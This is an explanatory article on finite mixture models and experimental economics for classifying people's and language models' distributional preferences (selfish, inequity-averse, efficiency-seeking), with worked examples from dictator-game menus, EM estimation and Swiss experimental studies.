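# Finite mixture models for classifying AI agents as selfish, inequity-averse or efficiency-seeking

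## The three preference types and the choices that tell them apart

A finite mixture model is a statistical model of a population made up of a few distinct groups, where nobody can directly observe who belongs to which group. Economists fit these models to people's decisions about money, in which one person's earnings trade off against another's. They then estimate what each group wants, how common it is and which group each person probably belongs to. More recently, researchers have given the same kind of decisions to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and estimated preferences from the answers. An AI agent that bargains or spends a budget on someone's behalf has to treat other people's payoffs in some way, and the economists' method provides terms for describing how.

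Much of this work sorts choosers into three types. Selfish choosers look only at their own payoff. Inequity-averse choosers dislike a gap between their own payoff and the other person's, whoever has more, and will give up money to narrow it. Efficiency-seeking choosers want the largest combined payoff, regardless of who gets it. The labels describe patterns of choice, so a researcher can apply them to software without deciding whether the software feels anything.

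### The dictator game and the two weights

The simplest experiment on such preferences is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. In experiments, dictators give away around 20 percent on average, according to *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2025. Gifts cluster at nothing and half the sum, as Capraro, Halpern and Perc report in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (2022).

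Experimenters usually keep the players anonymous and run the game once, which removes reputation and the hope of a return favour as reasons to give. The recipient also can't refuse the dictator's split. In the related ultimatum game, the second player can reject an offer, leaving both with nothing, so a generous offer may only be an attempt to avoid rejection.

The game becomes more informative when the experimenter varies what generosity costs. The dictator then faces a menu, meaning a choice between two or more allocations of money to oneself and another. An allocation written (600, 200) gives the chooser 600 and the other person 200. To get from choices to preferences, Fehr and Charness use a utility function with two parameters:

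U = (1 − α) × own + α × other, if own is less than other

U = (1 − β) × own + β × other, if own is at least as large as other

Here α is the weight on the other person's payoff when the chooser is behind, and β is the weight when the chooser is ahead. The remaining weight goes on the chooser's own payoff. A negative α or β means the chooser would rather the other person had less.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, use the same function and note that a person who is ahead will pay up to β/(1 − β) to raise the other's payoff by one unit, while a person who is behind will pay up to α/(1 − α). A person who is ahead will therefore pay up to 1 unit at β = 0.5 and up to 1.50 at β = 0.6. At α = −0.5 the formula gives −1/3, so a person who is behind would give up as much as 33 cents to take a dollar away from somebody better off.

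The types are regions, or single points, in the space of the two weights:

- A selfish type has α = β = 0.
- An inequity-averse type has α below zero and β above zero. It values the other's payoff when ahead and resents it when behind.
- An altruistic type has both weights above zero. Efficiency-seekers are a special case, and in the pure case α = β = 0.5, so that utility is simply half the total payoff.

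Some choosers have two negative weights, and economists call them spiteful or competitive. Some menus cannot distinguish them from inequity-averse choosers.

### How two older models fit in

Most studies of the subject, including those on language models, take their notation from one of two papers, and the notations clash. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), start from the chooser's own payoff and subtract a penalty for each kind of gap. With a for their α and b for their β, the two-player version is

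U = own − a × max(other − own, 0) − b × max(own − other, 0)

For a chooser who is behind, this becomes (1 + a) × own − a × other. The weight on the other's payoff is −a, so the α used here is Fehr and Schmidt's α with the sign flipped. For a chooser who is ahead, the formula becomes (1 − b) × own + b × other, so β is the same in both conventions. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for aversion to being behind, which correspond to weights of −0.6 to −1.0 here.

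Fehr and Schmidt also assume that b is at least zero and below one, since a person with b = 1 would throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead. They assume that b is no larger than a, reasoning that being behind hurts more than being ahead.

*Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) uses ρ for β and σ for α, with the same signs. It classifies preferences by the ranges of these two weights: competitive when σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0, "difference averse" when σ < 0 < ρ < 1, and social-welfare when both weights are positive and ρ is at least as large as σ. A further parameter lowers both weights when the other player has misbehaved, so it drops out in a dictator game, where the other player has done nothing.

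Behind the social-welfare range stands a more specific idea. Charness and Rabin suppose that people care about their own payoff, about the total and about whoever has least. Let λ be the weight on social welfare as against one's own payoff, and δ the share of that concern which goes to the worst-off player. For two players, Fehr and Charness derive

α = λ(1 − δ) / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) and β = λ / (1 + λ(1 − δ))

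Setting λ = 1 and δ = 0 gives the pure efficiency-seeker, with both weights at one half. Setting λ = 1 and δ = 1 gives α = 0 and β = 1, which describes a chooser who considers only the smaller of the two payoffs. Economists call this preference maximin, and it is easy to mistake for inequity aversion.

### Four menus

Suppose an inequity-averse chooser has α = −0.5 and β = 0.6. Being ahead bothers this chooser slightly more than being behind, which breaks Fehr and Schmidt's assumption, but Bruhin and colleagues allow for such people in their classification. This doesn't affect the choices below, because α enters only one of the four menus, where any negative value leads to the same choice. The table shows each type's choice, followed by the utilities of the left-hand and right-hand allocations.

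| Menu (own, other) | Selfish (α = β = 0) | Inequity-averse (α = −0.5, β = 0.6) | Efficiency-seeking (α = β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (600, 200) or (500, 500) | (600, 200); 600 against 500 | (500, 500); 360 against 500 | (500, 500); 400 against 500 |
| (400, 400) or (400, 750) | indifferent; 400 against 400 | (400, 400); 400 against 225 | (400, 750); 400 against 575 |
| (600, 200) or (380, 380) | (600, 200); 600 against 380 | (380, 380); 360 against 380 | (600, 200); 400 against 380 |
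| (100, 0) or (50, 50) | (100, 0); 100 against 50 | (50, 50); 40 against 50 | indifferent; 50 against 50 |

Suppose the chooser can pick (600, 200) or (500, 500), with their own payoff listed first. The equal split gives the chooser 100 less and the other person 300 more. An inequity-averse chooser values (600, 200) at 0.4 × 600 + 0.6 × 200 = 360, and so prefers the equal split, which is worth 500. An efficiency-seeker also prefers the equal split, because it raises the total from 800 to 1,000. A researcher who used only menus of this sort would see many generous choices but couldn't tell which of these motives lay behind them.

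The choice between (400, 400) and (400, 750) distinguishes efficiency-seekers from inequity-averse choosers. Raising the other person's payoff to 750 costs the chooser nothing, so an efficiency-seeker does it. An inequity-averse chooser values (400, 750) at only 1.5 × 400 − 0.5 × 750 = 225, and so prefers the equal allocation, which is worth 400. Charness and Rabin gave this choice to 26 students in Berkeley, and 69 percent took (400, 750). These students were not necessarily efficiency-seekers, because, as Fehr and Charness point out, a selfish chooser earns 400 either way and might have done the same. The 31 percent who chose (400, 400) were not necessarily inequity-averse, since a spiteful chooser would also choose it.

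Making the generous option slightly worse for the chooser removes the selfish chooser's tie. Between (400, 400) and (375, 750), a selfish chooser picks the first, and only someone with α above one fifteenth picks the second. Charness and Rabin offered this choice to 48 participants in Barcelona and 32 in Berkeley, and close to half in each place gave up 25 so that the other person would get 350 more. This is good evidence that many students put a positive weight on the payoff of someone richer than themselves, though the weight could be very small, because the other person gained fourteen units for each one the chooser gave up.

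When the choice is between (600, 200) and (380, 380), the equal split lowers the total, because the chooser loses 220 and the other person gains only 180. The efficiency-seeker therefore takes (600, 200), as the selfish chooser does, and only the inequity-averse chooser takes the equal split. This choice and the one between (600, 200) and (500, 500) together separate all three types without any ties. The selfish chooser takes the unequal allocation both times, the inequity-averse chooser takes the equal one both times, and the efficiency-seeker takes the equal one only when it raises the total.

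The types separate this neatly partly because of the payoffs chosen. A chooser prefers (500, 500) to (600, 200) whenever β exceeds 0.25, and (380, 380) to (600, 200) whenever β exceeds 0.55. Someone with α = −0.5 and β = 0.4 is inequity-averse by definition but would make the same choices as an efficiency-seeker on these two menus. Each menu shows only whether a weight is above or below one threshold. Fehr and Charness therefore call for choices at many different prices, on menus where helping the other person costs the chooser money and on menus where the chooser gains money by helping.

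Maximin choosers can also be mistaken for inequity-averse ones. Both types take (500, 500), (380, 380) and (50, 50), so a subject who keeps choosing equal splits has not yet shown a dislike of inequality as such. Maximin choosers are indifferent between (400, 400) and (400, 750), but paying the chooser slightly more for falling behind separates the two types. Given (400, 400) or (420, 750), a maximin chooser takes the second for the extra 20, while an inequity-averse chooser with α = −0.5 values it at only 255 and takes the first. Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), found that efficiency, maximin and selfishness together could account for most of their data, and that Fehr and Schmidt's theory missed important patterns.

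### What dividing a fixed sum cannot reveal

The ordinary dictator game fixes the total, as the menu (100, 0) or (50, 50) does, and this makes it a poor instrument for telling the types apart. Let the dictator divide 100 and give away s. Up to an equal split the dictator is ahead, and utility is

(1 − β)(100 − s) + βs = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Up to the equal split, utility rises with s if β is above one half and falls if β is below it. Beyond the equal split, the dictator is behind, and utility falls with each further unit given as long as α is below one half. A dictator with these linear preferences therefore gives either nothing or exactly half, and gives half only if β is above one half.

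For the pure efficiency-seeker, the slope is zero everywhere. Every division of 100 yields a utility of 50, so no split is evidence for or against the type. Bland notes in *Mixture models* that when a token is worth as much to one player as to the other, any choice is optimal for someone who cares about group earnings. Capraro and colleagues observe that theories in which people care about the total cannot explain giving in the dictator game.

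Choosers who are nearly efficiency-seeking are a worse problem, because their choices give clear evidence for the wrong type. Someone with α = β = 0.45 keeps all 100 and looks selfish, while someone with almost the same preferences, α = 0.45 and β = 0.55, splits the 100 evenly and looks inequity-averse.

Human data also fit the linear form poorly. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in which about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, 20 percent gave half and 60 percent gave something in between, which a linear chooser would almost never do. They concede that the data refute the prediction and suggest that the dislike of being ahead may grow more than proportionally with the gap, which would make intermediate gifts optimal and explain the 60 percent. Even with this change, the game cannot identify efficiency-seekers, because the total payoff is the same whatever the dictator gives.

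The same caution applies to language models that divide a fixed pool. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* had models play the ultimatum game with pools of 2 to 10 and used the average offer to estimate β. The total is fixed unless the responder refuses, and the possibility of refusal adds another confound. Under the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assume, even a wholly selfish proposer earns the most by offering about a third. A model that offers a third or more may therefore be averse to being ahead, or may just be making offers that get accepted.

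### What a mixture model estimates

Suppose many subjects have each made several choices from menus like these. A subject is the unit that the researcher assumes has one preference type. In studies of humans, that unit is a person, but with language models it is less obvious what the unit should be. The researcher proposes that the population contains, say, three types, without fixing their weights in advance, and then estimates the weights and group sizes that make the observed choices most probable.

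The mixture model estimates an α and a β for each type, along with a choice precision, which measures how reliably subjects pick the option they value more. It also estimates the type shares, which are the fractions of subjects who belong to each type. From these estimates the researcher can calculate each subject's posterior type probabilities, which are the probabilities of belonging to each type given that subject's choices. Bruhin and colleagues stress that the weights come from the data, so nobody has to assume beforehand that a selfish type exists. The researcher does have to choose the number of types, by comparing how well models with different numbers fit the data.

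Choice precision matters because real choices are noisy and the options on some menus are closer in utility than on others. The inequity-averse chooser in the table prefers (500, 500) to (600, 200) by 140 units of utility, but (380, 380) to (600, 200) by only 20. Under the choice rule that Bruhin and colleagues use, with a precision of 0.01 per unit, this chooser would take the preferred option about 80 percent of the time on the first menu and about 55 percent on the second. A single choice of (600, 200) over (380, 380) is therefore weak evidence against inequity aversion, and a subject has to answer many menus before the posterior probabilities settle near zero or one.

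Bland distinguishes two kinds of mixture that are easy to confuse. In one, each participant has a single type for every decision, so a share of 40 percent means 40 percent of participants. In the other, a participant may switch types between decisions, so a share of 40 percent means 40 percent of decisions. The type shares discussed here are shares of participants.

A single pair of weights estimated for the whole population may not describe anyone in it. Suppose half the population are pure efficiency-seekers and half have the inequity-averse weights used above. The average weights are α = 0 and β = 0.55. A chooser with those weights would be indifferent between (400, 400) and (400, 750), and also between (600, 200) and (380, 380). Yet every member of the population has a definite preference on both menus, and the two halves prefer opposite options.

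Average weights also misdescribe many real subjects. Fehr and Charness summarise a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi in which the mean weights across dictator experiments were α = −0.266 and β = 0.387. A linear chooser with that β would give nothing in an ordinary dictator game, although many of the people included in the average give half. Bruhin and colleagues estimated average weights for 160 Swiss university students and got positive values for both, roughly 0.08 to 0.10 when behind and about 0.25 when ahead. A person with those weights never willingly lowers anyone's payoff. Up to 20 percent of subjects in the same experiment did so, even at a cost to themselves, and a model with a single average chooser can only treat their behaviour as error. This matters because, as Bruhin and colleagues observe, a minority willing to reject unfair offers in an ultimatum game can force selfish proposers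 to make fair ones.

### Terms for language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. A draw is one sampled answer to a given prompt. The sampling temperature controls how random the draws are. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, a temperature under one makes the likeliest tokens even likelier, a temperature over one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at zero the model always produces the most likely token. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that this sampling rule has the same mathematical form as the economists' model of noisy choice, with temperature as the scale of the noise, so raising the temperature acts much like lowering choice precision. The match is closest when the answer is a single token. A model with reasoning switched on first generates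 a long intermediate text, and randomness at any point in that text can affect the answer. Researchers can collect many answers just by repeating a prompt; *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* ran each of its ultimatum-game configurations 100 times at a temperature of one. They can also vary the model, either within a model family (related models from one developer) or across families. Or they can add a persona, an instruction that tells the model whom to act as or what to care about, such as "maximise your own earnings". A milder change is a prompt variant, which rewords the task without changing its payoffs.

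The utility function above depends only on payoffs, so changing the prompt but not the payoffs should not affect an agent's choices. People's choices, however, do depend on wording. Capraro and colleagues describe experiments in which participants chose between an equal allocation and an unequal one with a larger total. More people chose the larger total when the experimenters labelled it "more generous", and more chose the equal allocation when it was labelled "more fair".

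## How economists estimated the types in people

A mixture model needs many choices per person, so Bruhin and colleagues recruited 200 students at two universities in Zurich and had each make 117 choices between two allocations in February 2010. In May, 174 of them made the same choices again. Each student earned real money from three of the choices, picked at random. The researchers excluded 14 of the 174 because they switched back and forth several times as the price of helping rose, which no pair of weights can explain, and analysed the other 160.

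### The menus

Thirty-nine of the choices were dictator games, in three groups of 13. The chooser was behind in both allocations in the first group, ahead in both in the second, and behind in one and ahead in the other in the third. None of the games offered an equal split. Within a group, the games differed in how much the chooser had to give up to change the other person's payoff by one unit. Moving from (470, 730) to (190, 1010), for example, costs the chooser 280 and gives the other person 280, so only someone with α above one half would do it. The researchers set these rates to measure weights near zero most finely, because they wanted to tell a slightly generous person from a selfish one.

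The other 78 choices repeated the same 39 menus twice, each time after a move by the other player. The move was kind in half of these games and unkind in the other half. In one game, the other player could have imposed (550, 530) but instead let the chooser decide between (1050, 270) and (690, 390). This was kind because both options give the chooser more and the other player less than (550, 530). Rewarding the kindness by taking (690, 390) costs the chooser 360 and gives the other player only 120, so the chooser needs a weight above 0.75 on the other's payoff. Any difference between these choices and those on the plain menus must come from reciprocity, which the researchers measured with two more parameters. One shifts the weight on the other's payoff after a kind act, and the other shifts it after an unkind act.

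### From choices to type probabilities

Let s stand for a type's choice precision and U for its utility, given its two weights and two reciprocity parameters. A subject of that type who faces allocations X and Y picks X with probability

P(X) = exp(s × U(X)) / [exp(s × U(X)) + exp(s × U(Y))]

Economists call this the logit rule. At s = 0 the subject tosses a coin, and as s grows the subject becomes nearly certain to take the better option. The likelihood of everything subject i chose, if i belongs to type k, is the product over all the menus:

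f_k(i) = P(first choice) × P(second choice) × … × P(last choice)

Nobody observes the subject's type, so the mixture model averages over the K possible types, using the type shares π as weights:

ℓ(i) = π_1 f_1(i) + π_2 f_2(i) + … + π_K f_K(i)

The researcher then looks for the weights, precisions and shares that make the sum of log ℓ(i) over all subjects as large as possible. Each product over menus sits inside the sum over types, and this is how the model holds a subject to one type for all 117 choices. Once the estimates are in hand, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that subject i belongs to type k:

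τ_k(i) = π_k f_k(i) / ℓ(i)

These probabilities can change a lot after only a few choices. Suppose a subject faces ten menus on which helping lowers the chooser's payoff but raises the total. A selfish type helps with probability 0.1 on each menu, an efficiency-seeking type helps with probability 0.8, and each type makes up half the population. If the subject helps six times, the likelihood of that particular sequence of choices is 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴ = 0.000419 for the efficiency-seeking type and 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴ = 0.00000066 for the selfish type. The ratio is 639 to 1, so the posterior probability that the subject is efficiency-seeking is 639/640, or about 0.998.

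Replacing one unhelpful choice with a helpful one multiplies the odds by (0.8/0.1) × (0.9/0.2) = 36. A subject who helped five times would have a posterior of 0.95, one who helped four times 0.33, and one who helped three times 0.01. But the calculation compares only the types on the list. Someone who tossed a coin on every menu would help about five times and so have a posterior probability of 0.95 of being an efficiency-seeker, although neither type describes a coin-tosser.

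### Estimating the types with the EM algorithm

In the example the types' behaviour was given, but in practice the researcher has to estimate it along with the shares. The difficulty is circular, since one needs the types to classify the subjects and the classified subjects to estimate the types. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets round this by alternating between the two tasks:

1. Start from a guess at each type's parameters and share.
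2. Compute every subject's posterior type probabilities under the current guess (the expectation step).
3. Set each type's new share to the average of its posterior probabilities. Then re-estimate each type's parameters from all the subjects' choices, counting each subject in proportion to the probability of belonging to that type (the maximisation step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

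Suppose five subjects face the ten menus and help 0, 1, 4, 6 and 9 times, and the starting guess is the same as above. The table shows how the estimates change, along with the posterior for the subject who helped four times.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish type's rate of helping | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Efficiency-seeking type's rate of helping | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
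| Share of the efficiency-seeking type | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Posterior for efficiency-seeking, subject who helped four times | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The model first classifies the doubtful subject as probably selfish and ends up classifying them as almost certainly efficiency-seeking, even though their choices have not changed. The classification changes because the estimated efficiency-seeking type has moved closer to those choices. That type now helps on only 63 percent of menus, so its name fits less well than it did at the start. When a mixture model's types are estimated, the researcher has to interpret each type from the final estimates.

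No round of EM can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local peak, so researchers usually run it from several starting points. Bruhin and colleagues began with an EM-type algorithm and then maximised the likelihood directly.

### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type always improves the fit, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding when the improvement is large enough to justify another type. Two common rules are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both subtract a penalty for each parameter from the log likelihood. The penalty is 1 for AIC and half the logarithm of the number of observations for BIC.

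Bruhin and colleagues used neither AIC nor BIC to choose the number of types, because AIC tends to pick too many and BIC has done poorly in simulations of mixture models. In their data, going from three types to four adds six parameters and raises the log likelihood by 163 in the first session and by 150 in the second. To favor the fourth type, AIC requires a rise of more than 6 and BIC a rise of more than about 30, treating each of the 18,720 choices in a session as an observation. Both criteria would therefore have chosen four types over three by a wide margin. People of the same type still differ a little, and with this many choices even small differences can improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for an extra type. Neither criterion measures whether the extra type is distinct from the others.

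The normalized entropy criterion (NEC) does consider this. It starts from the entropy of the posterior type probabilities, which is the sum of −τ log τ over all subjects and types. A subject with posteriors of 0.998 and 0.002 adds only about 0.01 to the entropy, while a subject with 0.33 and 0.67 adds 0.63, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two types. The criterion divides the total by the gain in log likelihood over a model with a single type:

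NEC(K) = entropy(K) / [L(K) − L(1)]

A low NEC means that the model assigns subjects to types with little ambiguity relative to how much it improves the fit. With K = 1 the formula divides zero by zero, so the NEC cannot be used to test whether there is more than one type. The researchers had already ruled out a single type, because one average chooser could not explain the students who paid to lower someone's payoff. Among models with two, three and four types, the NEC was lowest for three in both sessions.

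The economists also checked whether the estimates from February matched those from May, as they should if the types are real. For the models with two and four types, statistical tests rejected equality with p-values below 0.001. For the three-type model, the shares and weights passed, but the parameter for positive reciprocity was less stable. A joint test that included it rejected stability (p = 0.009), while a joint test without it did not (p = 0.49).

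### Three types, none of them selfish

The table gives the estimates from the first session, with those from the second in brackets.

| | Strongly altruistic | Moderately altruistic | Behindness-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type share | 40.5% (35.6%) | 47.4% (54.4%) | 12.1% (10.0%) |
| Weight when behind (α) | 0.159 (0.193) | 0.065 (0.061) | −0.437 (−0.328) |
| Weight when ahead (β) | 0.463 (0.494) | 0.130 (0.095) | −0.147 (−0.048) |
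| Choice precision | 0.018 (0.019) | 0.032 (0.049) | 0.008 (0.015) |

Based on the first session's estimates, a strong altruist would pay up to 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead and up to 19 cents when behind. After a kind act, these rise to 159 and 45 cents. A moderate altruist would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The behindness-averse type would pay to take money from someone better off. When ahead, the weight it puts on the other person's payoff is not significantly different from zero. Bruhin and colleagues report that this type would pay 78 cents to take away a dollar, but that figure comes from entering α as 0.437 instead of −0.437. With the minus sign, their utility function gives 30 cents.

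None of these types is selfish, inequity-averse or purely efficiency-seeking. The behindness-averse students lack the concern for poorer people that would make them inequity-averse. The strong altruists come closest to efficiency-seeking, but they care far more about the other person's payoff when that person has less. In Charness and Rabin's terms, they put about 55 percent of their weight on social welfare, with roughly two thirds of that going to the payoff of whoever has least and one third to the total payoff.

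The evidence for the behindness-averse type is also the weakest. Its choice precision in the first session was so low that a member would choose an option worth 100 points more only 69 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for a moderate altruist. Nineteen students fell into this type in February and sixteen in May, but only nine did both times.

Across all three types, 121 of the 160 students, or 76 percent, received the same classification in both sessions. That is good agreement for a three-month gap, but well below what the posterior probabilities imply. Nearly all the posteriors were very close to zero or one, so almost no students should have been reclassified if they had all kept the same type. Some students may have changed their preferences. The posteriors may also be overconfident, because the likelihood treats 117 answers as independent evidence. If a student differs persistently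 from the type's average, that difference affects answers on many menus, and the model counts it as new evidence each time.

Bruhin and colleagues' most surprising result is that they found no selfish type, and they tested whether their method could have missed one. They simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 80 selfish subjects, 60 strong altruists and 20 others with negative weights, and fitted the three-type model to each. The model recovered the selfish group almost perfectly, even when a subject's errors carried over from one menu to the next. But the simulated selfish subjects replaced the moderate altruists. A smaller selfish group alongside the moderate altruists would be harder to detect, and a three-type model might well merge the two.

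The four-type model suggests that some moderate altruists may be nearly selfish. It splits them into two groups, and in the second session one group had α = 0.026 and β = 0.033. People with these weights would pay at most about 3 cents to give someone a dollar. The students in this group chose very consistently. Their weights are statistically different from zero, so they are not strictly selfish, but for most practical purposes they behave as if they were. Bruhin and colleagues set this model aside because its estimates changed between sessions; this group's share, for instance, rose from 17 percent of students in February to 25 percent in May. The data therefore support the claim that few students put exactly zero weight on others, but they don't show that nearly selfish students are rare.

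### Predicting other choices

Types are useful if they predict what people do in situations not used to estimate them. In the second session, the students also played ten trust games. If the other player trusted them, they could keep 1,200 points and leave the other player with nothing, or give the other player 900 points at a cost to themselves of between 0 and 900. Personality, cognitive ability and demographic measures explained 5.9 percent of the variation in their choices. Adding the prediction from each student's type raised this to 34.9 percent. Replacing that prediction with one based on weights estimated separately for each student gave 34.3 percent, but required 640 preference parameters instead of 12. In two games where students could pay to reward or punish another player, the corresponding figures were 3.5, 26.7 and 25.1 percent.

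Estimates made separately for each person do no better because they are noisy. Estimates for a type pool the choices of many people, so individual errors largely cancel out.

Some of the predictions failed. Behindness-averse students should never repay trust, since doing so means giving money to someone who has less, but they repaid it about as often as the moderate altruists when the cost was low or moderate. Both altruistic types punished unkind offers, which they should never do given their estimated weights. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and unkindness were much more obvious in these games than in the menus. If so, the types describe how people divide money better than they describe how people respond to being treated well or badly.

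### A second study finds different types

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, looked for types without assuming a utility function. They studied 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Each person made twelve choices, each among seven allocations along a line with the equal split in the middle. On some lines the chooser could pay to raise the other person's payoff, and on others to lower it.

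The researchers grouped people with an algorithm called DP-means, short for Dirichlet process means. It comes from Bayesian nonparametric statistics, a family of models in which the number of groups isn't fixed beforehand. They coded each choice as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is the allocation with the highest payoff for the chooser, 0 the one with the lowest, and 0.5 the equal split. This turns a person into a list of twelve numbers, or a point in a twelve-dimensional space. The algorithm starts with one cluster, centred on the average person. It then goes through the subjects and assigns each to the nearest centre, unless the squared distance to that centre exceeds a limit, in which case it opens a new cluster at that person's position. It moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats the process until nobody changes cluster. In effect it looks for a low value of

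sum of squared distances to the centres + limit × number of clusters

Someone who always picks the equal split lies at a squared distance of 12 × 0.5² = 3 from someone who always takes the most money. The method assigns each person to exactly one cluster, so it gives no posterior probabilities, and it doesn't estimate choice precision. The researcher still influences the number of clusters, because a tighter limit produces more.

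Fehr and colleagues settled on three clusters because the fit stopped improving there. The average squared distance fell by 0.17 to 0.29 when they went from one cluster to two, by 0.12 to 0.24 from two to three, and by only 0.01 to 0.03 from three to four. With two clusters, the selfish people merged with the inequality-averse in one data set and with the altruists in another. A fourth cluster held fewer than 2 percent of people in three of the data sets, and in the remaining one it split the inequality-averse group. With three clusters, the same types appeared in all four data sets:

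| Data set | People | Inequality-averse | Altruistic | Predominantly selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed twice, 2017 answers | 467 | 48.2% | 42.0% | 9.9% |
| Surveyed twice, 2020 answers | the same 467 | 45.2% | 38.8% | 16.1% |
| Surveyed in 2017 only | 348 | 53.7% | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| Surveyed in 2020 only | 916 | 45.5% | 30.5% | 24.0% |

The types are more stable than the share of people in each. Among the 467 people who answered twice, the share classified as selfish rose by more than half in three years, and it ranges from 10 to 24 percent in the table's estimates.

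The inequality-averse cluster chose equal splits whether this meant helping the other person or hurting them. The altruistic cluster also tended to choose equal splits when helping was possible, but would not give up points to hurt anyone. When each point given up brings the other person two, an efficiency-seeker goes past the equal split and gives as much as the menu allows. A maximin chooser would stop at the equal split, and would also choose the highest payoffs on any line where both rise together. The typical altruist in this study therefore looks more like a maximin chooser than an efficiency-seeker, much as the strong altruists in Zurich did. No separate efficiency-seeking type appears in either study.

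Fehr and colleagues then estimated weights for each cluster and used them to predict choices on new lines, where the same person got more in every allocation. Predictions from the three types matched the exact allocation 67 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. Weights estimated person by person did about as well (68 to 70 percent), and a single set of weights for everyone did worse (49 to 65 percent). Gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that used no theory of preferences, managed 28 to 33 percent, although it had reproduced the original twelve choices almost perfectly. The new lines were hard for such a method because the most equal allocation, which was always in the middle of the original lines, was now often at an end, and only a model that represents the gap between payoffs could locate it.

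### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement over selfishness is smaller than the labels make it seem. A moderate altruist with β = 0.13 will pay only 15 cents to give someone a dollar. On the lines that Fehr and colleagues used, this person would give up points only if each one brought the other person nearly seven. They would keep as much as possible on all but the steepest lines, so they would probably be placed in the predominantly selfish cluster. Unlike the Zurich menus, the later ones mostly could not detect altruism this weak.

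The inequality-averse cluster is harder to reconcile, since it contains about half of the general population and has no counterpart among the students. The utility function is not the reason, because Bruhin and colleagues' function allows a negative α together with a positive β, so their estimates could have included an inequity-averse type. The remaining explanations are differences in the subjects and in the menus they chose from.

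The best evidence that the results depend on who is sampled comes from two studies that Bruhin and colleagues cite. Kerschbamer (2015) developed a method for classifying people directly from their choices, without estimating a utility function, and tried it on 92 Austrian students. About 9 percent made choices consistent with strong inequity aversion, and about 11 percent made choices consistent with a weak form of it. Kerschbamer and Müller (2017) applied the same approach to a varied sample of 3,500 people in Germany and found that about two thirds were inequity-averse. Differences between the countries might explain some of this gap, but Bellemare and co-authors found less inequity aversion among young and highly educated people within the Netherlands. Fehr and colleagues also mention preliminary evidence that students may lack the inequality-averse type altogether.

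The menus may matter too, because none of the Zurich menus offered an equal split. Bruhin and colleagues point to an experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller in which one player proposed a split and the other could reject it. When the alternatives were (10, 10) and (17, 3), 71 percent of proposers chose the equal split. When the experimenters replaced (10, 10) with (9, 11), only 33 percent chose the fairer option. Some people apparently value exact equality for its own sake, and the Zurich experiment could not detect that preference.

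The later menus have the opposite problem. The equal split was always the middle one of seven options, so a person who picked the middle without much thought would look perfectly inequality-averse. The three-type model still predicted choices well on the new lines, where the middle option was no longer the equal one, which counts against this as a general explanation. But the hit rates pool all three types, so some of the inequality-averse cluster may still be people who like the middle. Giving the later menus to students, or the Zurich menus to a general sample, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the menus and how much from the samples.

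### Types fixed in advance

Many researchers define the types in advance and estimate only how common each one is. This requires far fewer choices per subject, and the types keep their theoretical meanings. But every subject must be assigned to one of the types, even if none fits well. Bruhin and colleagues compare their results with two experiments by Iriberri and Rey-Biel that used four such types. In the first, 44 percent of subjects were selfish, 25 percent inequity-averse, 22 percent concerned with social welfare and 10 percent competitive. In the second, 54 percent were selfish. Bruhin and colleagues argue that many of these selfish subjects were really moderate altruists, for whom selfishness was the nearest type available. Moderate altruists made up 47 to 54 percent of the Zurich students, which is consistent with this argument, but the subjects and menus were different, so the match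 could be a coincidence.

Bland's *Mixture models* reanalyses an experiment in which Andreoni and Vesterlund had 142 people each divide eight different budgets between themselves and another person. It assumes that people are selfish, efficiency-seeking or maximin, and estimates the shares at 45, 15 and 39 percent. Andreoni and Vesterlund had assigned each person to the nearest type and got 43, 21 and 35 percent, so two quite different methods gave similar results. But nobody in the experiment could pay to reduce another person's payoff, so the maximin share may include inequity-averse people.

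The agreement disappears when Bland estimates the model separately for each sex. For men, the estimated maximin share is 98 percent, compared with the 25 percent that Andreoni and Vesterlund found. For women, the selfish and efficiency-seeking shares are each near one half, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The prior standard deviation was about 0.24, so the estimates became less certain once the data were included, which suggests that the estimation went wrong. Bland had warned that the simplest version of the model, with one choice precision for everybody, would probably give some strange results.

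Different assumptions about noise can change the estimated share of each type, even when the types and nearly all the data stay the same. Conte and Moffatt (2010), in *The Econometric Modelling of Social Preferences*, reanalysed a 96-subject experiment by Cappelen and co-authors. Two players each invested money at a rate of return the experimenters assigned, and each then proposed how to divide the joint earnings. The types differ in what they consider fair. Suppose one player invests 100 and earns 400, while the other invests 300 and earns 600. A strict egalitarian thinks the first player should get half the total, 500. A liberal egalitarian divides the total in proportion to investment, so the first player would get 250. A libertarian thinks each player should keep what they earned, which gives the first player 400.

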